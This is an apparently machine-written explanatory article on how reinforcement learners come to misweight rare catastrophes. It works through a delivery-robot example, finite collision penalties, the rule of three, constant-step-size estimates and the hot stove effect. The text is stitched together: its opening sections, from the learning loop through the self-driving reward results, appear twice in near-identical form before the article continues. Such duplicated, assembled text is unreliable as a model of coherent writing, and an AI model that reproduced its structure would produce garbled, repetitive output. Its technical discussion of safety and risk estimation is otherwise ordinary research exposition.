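# How rare catastrophes in training shape the weight reinforcement learners give to harm

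## What a reinforcement learner knows about harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher in future. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robots, driving systems and language models. An agent trained this way also acquires a risk attitude, a pattern of accepting or refusing gambles. This attitude depends partly on the scores designers assign to bad outcomes, and partly on how often, and in what form, bad outcomes occurred in training. Serious accidents are rare and designers work to keep them rare, so an agent can finish training with almost no evidence about them.

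### The learning loop

A reinforcement learner might be a robot that carries parcels from a depot to a clinic. Its state at each moment consists of its position, its battery level and what its cameras show. It chooses an action, such as turning left, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number. Each trip is an episode, a training run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training consists of changing that rule.

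The robot has two routes. The slow one, through quiet streets, earns a total reward of 8. The fast one crosses a busy junction and earns 10, because the parcel arrives sooner, but on one fast trip in 10,000 the robot hits a pedestrian. (The figures are invented, and the slow route is for now perfectly safe.)

To choose well, the agent has to consider all the rewards that follow an action, not just the next one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the value function as the total reward an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. The Q-function does the same for a state and a first action. Both usually multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. Harm that arrives later than the gain is therefore discounted more heavily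 than the gain.

The agent does not start with these values. It has only a value estimate, a learned prediction that it corrects as it goes. In Q-learning, one of the classic algorithms, the correction after each step is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it landed in. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the agent's current estimate for the best action a′ available from there, and it is zero if the episode has ended. The bracket as a whole is therefore a surprise: what the step turned out to be worth, minus what the agent had predicted. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise the estimate absorbs. If the robot's estimate for the fast route stands at 6, a trip ends with a reward of 10 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4. (This treats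 the whole trip as one step.)

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another was better, so training includes exploration, in which the agent deliberately tries actions that do not currently look best. A common rule is to choose an action at random a small fraction of the time.

A standard learner maximises expected reward, which is the average reward across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the designers set a penalty of 50,000 for a collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 50,000/10,000 = 5, and the slow route is better. With a penalty of 1,000, the fast route is worth 9.9, and the robot should take it every time. The two routes are worth the same at a penalty of 20,000.

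Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, a result that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates. With unlimited experience and exact estimates, the robot would weigh a rare disaster at exactly its probability times its penalty. To meet the proof's condition, however, it would have to take the fast route infinitely often and hit an unlimited number of pedestrians. Real agents depart from the ideal weighting, and some are too careless while others are too timid.

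### Catastrophes, and why a penalty cannot say "never"

A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that the people responsible for the agent would not accept it even once, including during training. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses much the same standard, letting an agent make ordinary mistakes while it learns but ruling out catastrophic actions altogether because they are orders of magnitude worse. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead defines catastrophe as irreparable harm, which includes serious medical errors and robotic vehicle crashes as well as society-scale disasters. These definitions can give different answers when, for example, a pedestrian fully recovers from a collision, since the harm was not irreparable but no overseer would accept it as a training step.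 In practice, human overseers often define catastrophes by what they block.

It is hard to design a reward that tells an agent never to cause a particular outcome. Abel and colleagues illustrate their method with a small grid in which reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and falling into a lava pit gives −200. Suppose the only way to the goal carried some probability p of slipping into the lava, and standing still earned nothing. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward for trying to reach the goal would be (1 − p) − 200p, which is positive for any p below 1 in 201. An agent maximising this reward would therefore accept nearly a half-percent chance of the outcome it was never supposed to cause.

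A larger penalty lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. At a penalty of 50,000, the delivery robot should take the fast route once the chance of a collision falls below 1 in 25,000; at a penalty of a billion, it should do so below 1 in 500 million. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly which preferences a designer can express as expected cumulative reward, and identifies the condition responsible for the threshold. This condition is continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. For the robot, some probability of collision must make the fast route exactly as attractive as the slow one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same family of conditions in terms of value. On this account, a reward function can encode only goals without incommensurability,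 meaning that everything at stake can be traded against everything else on one scale.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, suppose an outcome so bad that adding any chance of it to a safe prospect makes that prospect worse than every other safe prospect. They show that this ranking violates continuity, so no single-number reward can represent it. They propose a reward made of two numbers instead, with the agent comparing options on safety first and using ordinary reward only to break ties. In their example, the agent passes up a high-reward region of a grid because the way there is more dangerous, but heads for the richer side wherever both sides are equally safe.

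If the quiet streets carry even a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision, a robot that follows this rule strictly never leaves the depot. Most overseers do not want that either. They would not accept a collision, but they still send robots out, so they accept some small probability of one. A finite penalty could therefore plausibly describe what people want. But someone has to choose its size, and that choice fixes how much risk is acceptable, whether or not anyone has worked out the amount.

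### The harm, the penalty and the harm weight

A collision's severity, the penalty designers set for it, and the trained robot's harm weight are different things that are easy to confuse. Severity is the harm done to people, such as broken bones and relatives' grief, and training doesn't change it. The penalty is a number in the reward function. The harm weight is how much expected reward a trained agent will give up to avoid a harmful outcome, as shown by its choices.

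Testers could measure the robot's harm weight by gradually lengthening its detour, so that the slow route earns less and less reward, and noting when the robot abandons it. An exact learner with a collision penalty of 50,000 would give up as much as 5 units of reward to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision. If this robot switches to the fast route as soon as the detour reduces its reward by more than 1 unit, it behaves as though the penalty were 10,000, a fifth of what its designers set.

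In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on published reward functions for self-driving cars. They chose ten papers for detailed study and could compute scores for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway than to staying parked. Knox and colleagues then calculated the crash rate at which each function scores driving and staying parked equally. For all nine, that rate was higher than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest function, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would score at least as well as staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

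Those results concern the penalty before any learning takes place, and they show how far it can drift from the harm it stands for. Knox and colleagues also looked at how this happens, and found that all eight research teams that described their reward design had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the trained car drove to their satisfaction. A reasonable argument for a light penalty is that a beginner that crashes constantly under a heavy one may correctly learn that it should not drive at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a light collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, which keeps the training aid separate from the statement of how bad a crash is. That seems right to me in principle, but it only works if someone has decided what the true value is.

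## What a reinforcement learner knows about harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher in future. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robots, driving systems and language models. The agent also acquires a risk attitude, a general pattern of accepting or refusing gambles. This attitude depends partly on the scores designers assign to bad outcomes and partly on how often, and in what form, those outcomes occurred in training. Serious accidents are rare, and designers work to keep them rare, so an agent can finish training with almost no evidence about them.

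### The learning loop

A reinforcement learner might be a robot that carries parcels from a depot to a clinic. Its state at each moment consists of its position, its battery level and what its cameras show. It chooses an action, such as turning left, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Each trip is an episode, a training run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training consists of changing that rule.

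The robot has two routes. The slow one, through quiet streets, earns a total reward of 8. The fast one crosses a busy junction and earns 10, because the parcel arrives sooner, but on one fast trip in 10,000 the robot hits a pedestrian. (The figures are invented, and the slow route is for now perfectly safe.)

To choose well, an agent has to consider later rewards as well as the next one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, defines the value function as the total reward an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. The Q-function is the total it can expect if it takes a particular action first and then follows the policy. Both multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of what it would count for now. When an action's harm arrives later than its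 gain, discounting therefore reduces the weight of the harm relative to the gain.

The agent does not start with these values. It has only a value estimate, a learned prediction that it corrects as it goes. In Q-learning, one of the classic algorithms, the correction after each step is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it landed in. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the agent's current estimate for the best action a′ available from there, and it is zero if the episode has ended. The bracket as a whole is therefore a surprise: what the step turned out to be worth, minus what the agent had predicted. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise the estimate absorbs. If the robot's estimate for the fast route stands at 6, a trip ends with a reward of 10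 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4. (This treats the whole trip as one step.)

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another was better, so during training it also explores, deliberately trying actions that do not currently look best. Commonly, the agent picks an action at random a small fraction of the time.

A standard learner maximises expected reward, the average reward across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty of 50,000 from the trip's reward if there is a collision. The fast route is then worth 10 − 50,000/10,000 = 5, so the slow route is better. With a penalty of 1,000, the fast route is worth 9.9, and the robot should take it. The two routes are worth the same at a penalty of 20,000.

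Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true optimal values provided the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, a result that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates. With unlimited experience and exact estimates, the robot would weigh a rare disaster at exactly its probability times its penalty. Real agents depart from this ideal, some by being too careless and others by being too timid. Meeting the convergence condition would also require the robot to try the fast route infinitely often, running down an unlimited number of pedestrians.

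### Catastrophes, and why a penalty cannot mean "never"

A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that the people overseeing the agent would not accept it even once, including during training. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use much the same test. They let an agent make ordinary mistakes while it learns but rule out catastrophic actions because those are orders of magnitude worse. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead define catastrophe as irreparable harm, which includes serious medical errors and crashed robotic vehicles as well as society-scale disasters. A collision from which a pedestrian fully recovers might not meet that definition, but no overseer would accept it as a training step. In practice, overseers often define catastrophes by what they block.

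A reward function can't easily express that something must never happen. Abel and colleagues illustrate their method with a small grid in which reaching the goal gives +1 and falling into a lava pit gives −200. If the only way to the goal carried a probability p of slipping into the lava, and the alternative was to stand still for no reward, the attempt would have an expected reward of (1 − p) − 200p, ignoring discounting. This is positive for any p below 1 in 201, so an agent maximising this reward would accept nearly a 0.5% chance of the outcome its designers wanted to exclude.

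A larger penalty lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. At a penalty of 50,000, the delivery robot should take the fast route once the chance of a collision falls below 1 in 25,000; at a penalty of a billion, once it falls below 1 in 500 million. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a designer can express as expected cumulative reward. The threshold comes from one of their conditions, continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the robot, some probability of collision must make the fast route exactly as good as the slow one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that a reward function can encode only goals without incommensurable values, so everything at stake trades off against everything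 else on one scale.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) formalize "never" by supposing an outcome so bad that adding any chance of it, however small, to any safe prospect makes that prospect worse than every other safe prospect. They show that such an outcome violates continuity, so no single-number reward can represent it. They propose a two-number reward instead, with which the agent compares safety first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. In their example, an agent on a grid passes up a high-reward region because the route there is more dangerous, but heads for the higher-reward side wherever both sides are equally safe.

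If the rule is applied strictly and even the quiet streets carry a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision, the robot never leaves the depot. Most overseers do not want that either. They would not accept a collision, but they still send robots out onto the street, so they accept some small probability of one. A finite penalty could therefore plausibly describe what people want. But someone has to choose its size, and that choice determines how much risk the agent should run, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

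### The harm, the penalty and the harm weight

The badness of a collision, the penalty for it and the trained robot's harm weight are easy to confuse. The badness is the harm to the people injured, which training doesn't change. The penalty is the number the designers assigned to a collision in the reward function. The harm weight is how much expected reward a trained agent will give up to avoid a harmful outcome, as shown by its choices.

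Testers could measure the robot's harm weight by gradually lengthening the detour, which reduces the reward for the slow route, until the robot switches to the fast route. An exact learner with a collision penalty of 50,000 would give up as much as 5 units of reward to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision. If this robot switches as soon as the detour means giving up more than 1 unit, it behaves as though the penalty were 10,000, a fifth of what its designers wrote.

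Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, carried out a close relative of this test on published reward functions for self-driving cars. They chose ten papers for detailed study and could compute the relevant scores for nine. They began by comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. Then they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked come out equal. None of the nine required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

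Those results concern the penalty alone, before any learning takes place. Knox and colleagues also looked at how penalties end up so low. All eight research teams that described their reward design had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the trained car drove. There is a reasonable argument for a light penalty, because a beginner that crashes constantly under a heavy one may correctly learn that it can't drive safely, and then stop driving permanently. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a light collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, though this requires someone to have decided what the true value is.

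According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), road-vehicle safety standards such as ISO 26262 and SOTIF do not define safety in a way that designers could turn into a reward. A reward that penalizes only collisions gives a near miss the same score as passing at a safe distance. Some researchers have therefore added terms for the car's speed at impact or its distance from the nearest obstacle.

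Even a well-chosen penalty does not by itself determine how much weight a learner gives to harm, because that also depends on what it learns in training. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. The delivery robot might learn to avoid only the junction where its collisions happened and treat every other junction as safe.

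### Ignorance, misestimation and cheap disaster

A low harm weight can have quite different causes. If several robots all take the fast route on every trip, although their owners wanted the detour, an observer on the street can't tell them apart.

One of the robots may never have had a collision in training. About nine in ten training runs of 1,000 fast trips contain none, so this is the usual case. The robot is then ignorant of collisions, and its estimate of 10 agrees with everything that has happened to it. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes this as the hardest version of safe exploration, because the agent doesn't initially know which states are unsafe and its designers don't want it to find out by entering them. Plaut and colleagues write that, for an agent that can learn only by trying things, "any untried action could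 lead to paradise or disaster". Better arithmetic doesn't help, since the data contain no collisions. The information has to come from outside the robot's experience, for example from a person's warning or a simulated crash.

Another robot did have collisions and received the full penalty of 50,000 each time, yet its estimate for the fast route is 9 when the correct figure is 5. This is misestimation, because the robot had the evidence but its learning procedure handled it badly. The remedy is to change which experiences the procedure uses, how strongly the robot reacts to each, or what it retains. Misestimation can also make a robot too cautious. One that had a collision on one of its first trips may have an estimate far below 5 and accept a needlessly long detour.

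Suppose instead that a robot trained in a simulator where the penalty for a collision was only 50, and the robot then returned to the depot undamaged. The fast route's true value in that simulator was 9.995, and the robot's estimate may be exactly that. The robot correctly learned that a collision there was a small loss, and a million more trips would only make its estimate more precise. To make the robot give collisions more weight, the designers have to change the penalty or how a collision affects the robot's later rewards.

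The owners cannot tell which case they have from the robots' choices alone, but they can from the training records. They can count the collisions, compare the robot's estimate with the average reward the fast route produced, and check whether the penalty is in proportion to the injury. A fix for one fault can be useless for another. Raising the penalty from 50 to 50,000 would correct the robot from the cheap simulator, provided it then has enough collisions, but would do nothing for a robot that has never had one.

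## How rarely seen disasters enter a value estimate

Suppose the delivery robot's policy is fixed, so it takes the fast route on every trip and training changes only its value estimate for that route. Researchers call this task policy evaluation. It lets us study the effects of sampling separately from the effects of the robot changing its route as it learns.

### What a clean record rules out

If each episode independently has probability p of a disaster, the chance of seeing none in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. For small p this is roughly e^(−Np), because ln(1 − p) is close to −p. This approximation depends only on Np, the expected number of disasters. When Np is 1, about 37% of training runs contain no disaster, and when Np is 3, about 5% contain none.

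The second figure leads to the rule of three. If p were above about 3/N, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing a disaster in N episodes, so after N clean episodes, 3/N is the approximate upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate much above 1 in 100, but can't rule out a rate of 1 in 200.

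A small risk per trip can add up to a large risk per day. After 5,000 trips without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, so a fleet making 5,000 trips a day might have three collisions daily. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task. In its example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, we can be that confident for only 10 attempts.

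A value estimate includes no such limit. It is an average of past rewards. After 5,000 trips without a disaster, the estimate for a dangerous route is the same as for a perfectly safe one that gave the same rewards.

### A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 50,000

Suppose the detour gets shorter, so that the slow route now earns 9 while the fast route still earns 10. The fast route then earns 1 more per episode but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 50,000. Its true value relative to the slow route is 1 − 50,000/10,000 = −4, so the robot should take the slow route.

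If many copies of the robot each train for 5,000 episodes and estimate the fast route's value as the plain average of their results, about 61% of them will have no collision (e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607) and will estimate it at +1. Another 30% will have exactly one collision and estimate it at (5,000 − 50,000)/5,000 = −9. About 8% will have two and estimate −19, and the remaining 1% or so will estimate −29 or less. The average over all the copies is −4, which is the true value, but no single copy estimates −4, and the 61% that had no collision get the sign wrong.

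The copies also differ in harm weight. The correct amount to give up to avoid this risk is still 5 units per trip, but the 61% of copies that had no collision would give up nothing, and a copy that had one would give up 10. The same procedure therefore makes most robots careless and a minority too cautious. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in measuring how often a language model produces a rare harmful output. Plain sampling seldom produces one, so the estimated rate can be far too low or far too high.

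Longer training helps, but slowly. After 20,000 episodes, 14% of copies have still had no collisions, and after 30,000, 5% haven't. The improvement isn't steady, since the share of copies that favour the fast route rises from under 1% just before 50,000 episodes to 4% just after, when the accumulated gains begin to outweigh a single collision.

Estimating the size of the risk accurately takes much longer than getting the sign right. Frank (2009) calculates in the master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* that estimating a small probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 384/p samples. For the robot this means 3.84 million trips, including about 384 collisions. If collisions were a thousand times rarer, the robot would still need about 384 of them, which would take a thousand times as many trips.

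Designers could try to correct for a clean record by assuming the highest collision rate that the rule of three allows. After 5,000 clean trips, this would value the fast route at 1 − 50,000 × 0.0006 = −29, and the robot would refuse it even if it were perfectly safe. The two routes have equal value at a collision rate of 1 in 50,000, and ruling out anything higher takes about 150,000 clean trips. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them to make decisions. It recommends starting from whatever is already known about the event, which for the robot might include the junction's accident history.

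A learner that judges each action only by its worst possible outcome doesn't need to know how likely that outcome is, but it does need to discover that the outcome is possible. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a learner needs roughly 1/p samples for each pair of state and action, where p is the smallest probability of any possible transition.

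The corresponding bound for a standard learner does not depend on p, but rarity still affects the number of samples needed because it demands extreme accuracy. The bound applies to errors on a scale where each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error allowed. If a loss of 50,000 has to fit on that scale, the 5 units at stake in the robot's choice shrink to one ten-thousandth of it.

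### Estimates with a constant step size

A plain average gives every episode equal weight, which means using a step size of 1/N at the Nth episode. Many learners use a constant step size instead so they can keep adapting. The usual convergence proofs don't cover this, because they require the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum, but Frank notes that a small constant is often good enough in practice. A realistic value is 0.01, which *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) used to train a Q-learning agent for 500,000 episodes. The agent learned the main features of the correct values, but it started each episode in a random state and acted at random half the time, so it probably saw far more catastrophes than a robot on its normal rounds would.

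Suppose the robot uses a step size of 0.01 and its estimate has settled at +1 when a collision occurs. That episode's result is 1 − 50,000 = −49,999, so the new estimate is 1 + 0.01 × (−49,999 − 1) = −499. Each clean episode then closes 1% of the gap between the estimate and +1. After n of them the estimate is

1 − 500 × 0.99^n

which turns positive at n = 619. Collisions are 10,000 episodes apart on average, so most of the time there hasn't been one in the last 619 episodes. The probability of that is 0.9999^619, or 94%. If the robot keeps taking the fast route regardless, its estimate favours that route about 94% of the time.

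The estimate still averages −4 over the long run, but it spends long periods near +1 and short ones far below zero. Unlike with the plain average, more training does not help. Even after a million episodes and about 100 collisions, designers who stop training at an arbitrary moment have a 94% chance of deploying a robot with the wrong preference.

A smaller step size reduces the problem:

| Step size | Fall after one collision, starting from +1 | Clean episodes until positive again | Share of time the estimate is positive |
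|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | about 620 | 94% |
| 0.001 | 50 | about 3,900 | 67% |
| 0.0001 | 5 | about 16,100 | 11% |

But a small step size slows learning about everything else. At a step size of 0.0001, the arbitrary initial estimate still has 37% of the weight after 10,000 episodes.

### A formal model of rare events

So far each trip has counted as a single step. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) models an environment with many states, in which a rare event can interrupt normal operation at any time. Examples include a gust of wind that rolls a robot over and a failed link in a computer network. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state comes from one of two probability distributions. With probability 1 − ε(s) it comes from f, which describes normal conditions and depends on both s and a. With the small remaining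 probability ε(s) it comes from g, which depends on s but not on a.

Under their definition, a rare event must be one that the agent's actions can't bring about under normal conditions and that the environment can force to happen. Leaving it out must also greatly change the value of at least one state under the policy in question, so a one-in-a-million event that doesn't affect any state's value doesn't qualify.

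Temporal-difference (TD) learning methods, such as Q-learning, correct each estimate using the estimate for the next state. If each transition has a small probability ε of leading into a rare event, only about εN of N transitions will do so on average. The learner soon has plenty of data about normal conditions, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the few rare transitions. The estimate settles slowly because those transitions are infrequent, and it is noisy because each one changes it so much.

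Frank and colleagues tested this on randomly generated environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the agent entered with probability 0.001 per step. Ordinary rewards averaged about 1, and the reward for entering the rare state averaged about 10,000. The rare event was a windfall because one of the algorithms required positive rewards, but the sampling problem is the same for a catastrophe. They compared TD learning with methods that use importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they occur and reweights the results. The TD learner received 2,300 transitions for each one these methods received, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event, but its estimates were still worse.

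In a second test, the learner evaluated a fixed policy for building a telecommunications network among ten cities. The network had no spare links, and each link failed about once in four years. Because rewards ranged from about −10 million to 100,000, the researchers started with a step size of about 0.00003. The TD estimates varied widely and converged slowly over 2,000 simulated decades, but they reached the right value on longer runs.

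The simplest form of TD learning is also slow to update the estimates of earlier states after a loss. Suppose the robot's estimate is +1 everywhere and a collision at the junction lowers the junction's own estimate by 500. With a step size of 0.01, the estimate for the preceding street falls by only 5 on the next trip. It reaches its lowest point, about 185 below where it started, roughly 100 trips later, when the junction's estimate has largely recovered. Frank and colleagues used a version that updates recently visited states immediately, so the slow learning in their tests probably had more to do with the shortage of rare events than with this delay.

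Some rare disasters are easier to learn about. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, studied disasters that an agent reaches through a series of fairly ordinary steps. Averaging complete runs often takes a number of runs proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of the disaster. Cheng and Weare proved that a batch form of TD, which estimates each step's probability from the data and then solves for all the values together, can need far less data.

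Suppose a collision requires four things to go wrong in sequence, each with a probability of 1 in 10. Testers could start the robot 1,000 times at each stage, count how often it passes to the next, and multiply the four fractions to estimate the collision rate with a typical error of about 19%. Matching this accuracy by counting collisions on complete trips would take about 280,000 trips. The staged method needs far fewer runs but causes more collisions, about 100 from the 1,000 starts at the last stage compared with about 28 on the complete trips, so it suits a simulator much better than a street.

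The starting points matter too. When Cheng and Weare drew them according to how often the system naturally visits each state, the method's error grew exponentially with the number of states, and with 80 states the method usually produced no estimate. They also note that ordinary online TD, which updates after every step, would still converge very slowly.

In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) also use less extreme events. They fit a curve to the larger losses in the training data and extend it to losses too rare to measure directly. In a financial hedging task, policies trained this way lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained on the observed worst cases alone. But either approach works only where near misses and moderate losses occur. The 1-in-10,000 example has none, since every clean trip earns exactly the same, and in the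 model of Frank and colleagues a disaster can strike in a single jump from normal conditions.

### When the disaster depends on the action

Frank and colleagues assume that the chance of a rare event does not depend on the agent's current action. This is reasonable for gusts of wind and failed links, but not for collisions that happen only on the fast route. The assumption matters little when evaluating a fixed policy, because the chance of disaster in each state can be averaged over the actions the policy takes there.

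Whether the risk depends on the action matters much more when the agent compares actions. If a gust is equally likely and equally damaging whatever the robot does, a robot that has never met one overrates all its actions in that state by nearly the same amount, so their order stays the same as long as its estimates for later states are right. If only one action carries the risk, a robot that has taken that action without meeting a gust overrates it alone, and can rank it first when it should be last. This is why 61% of the copies preferred a route worth −4.

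When a risk depends on the action taken, the evidence is also split between actions. A robot that takes the fast route on one trip in 20 needs 100,000 trips to try it 5,000 times, and it can't learn about that junction from accidents elsewhere unless it generalises between places. A Q-learner can also make the opposite error of treating a risk as specific to one action when it isn't. When a gust strikes, the learner lowers its estimate only for the action it was taking, although no other action would have been safer.

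An agent that cannot change how often a disaster happens may still be able to change how much harm it does. Frank later let an agent design the telecommunications network itself. Links failed as often as before, but the agent built so many that a single failure no longer interrupted traffic. Failures then had almost no effect on value, so they no longer met the definition of rare events. Sampling them more often did not improve on SARSA, a standard TD method.

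## How an agent's own choices bias what it learns about risk

The robots in the previous section took the fast route on every trip, whatever they had learned about it. A real learner acts on its value estimates. Once its estimate for the fast route drops below its estimate for the slow one, it rarely takes the fast route and so collects little new evidence about it. Underestimates of the fast route's value can therefore last much longer than overestimates.

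### The hot stove effect

Suppose the fast route is slightly better than the slow one on average, but its rewards vary from trip to trip. A robot whose first few trips go unusually well overvalues the fast route and keeps taking it, so later trips bring its estimate down towards the true value. If the first few trips go badly, the robot undervalues the fast route and switches to the slow one. Its estimate then stays too low, because it makes no more trips that could raise it. As a group, the robots therefore avoid the fast route more than they should.

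In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, even a cold one. They showed that it biases learners against both risky and unfamiliar options. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also makes learners more likely to stick with options that really are bad.

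In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice. If the average payoff is positive, the learner tries it ten more times; if not, only once more. The learner then averages all the results. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, because ten new results dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

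The learner's arithmetic is correct, and the bias arises only because early results determine how much more evidence it collects. A learner that gives recent results more weight has the same bias. Ideal Bayesian learners, which account for sample size, are right on average, but most still end with a lower estimate than they started with. The bias fades as the learner collects more samples.

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves a stronger result for ε-greedy, the common rule of exploring through occasional random choices. In the paper's example, one lever always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average 0. If the random choices gradually become rarer without ever stopping, the probability that the algorithm picks the safe lever still approaches 1.

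The proof tracks the risky lever's running total. When the total is above zero, the algorithm pulls that lever almost every time, so the total moves quickly and soon falls below zero again. When it is below zero, the algorithm pulls the lever only in its occasional random choices, so the total hardly moves. The total therefore spends nearly all its time below zero. In simulations, the algorithm also avoided a gamble for a long time before favoring it, even though the gamble was strictly better than the safe option. Haupt and Narayanan removed the bias either by giving extra weight to results from actions the algorithm had been unlikely to choose or by adding a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions. None of their tests involved a rare, very large loss.

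In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that was meant to be risk-neutral became slightly risk-averse. The researchers suspect that noisy exploration during training caused this.

### Common losses and very rare ones

Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that the direction of the bias depends on how the gamble's payoffs are distributed. If good and bad surprises are equally likely and equally large, even a risk-neutral learner with an optimal learning policy may come to prefer a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average. But if the gamble usually pays slightly more than its average and occasionally far less, as is the case with most catastrophic risks, the learner can become risk-seeking.

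The delivery robot illustrates both cases. As before, suppose a clean fast trip earns 1 more than a slow one. Each robot takes the fast route until its average result there falls below the slow route's, then switches permanently. The table shows how many robots are on the wrong route after 5,000 trips.

| Chance of a loss per fast trip | Size of the loss | True advantage of the fast route | Robots on the wrong route |
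|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 | +0.2 | 75% (too cautious) |
| 1 in 5 | 25 | −4 | almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | +0.2 | 39% (too cautious) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | −4 | 61% (too careless) |

With the common loss, the hot stove effect dominates. About half the robots have a loss in their first three trips, and one loss that early makes them abandon a route that is actually better. Almost no robot makes the opposite mistake, because a robot that takes a bad route soon finds out that it is bad.

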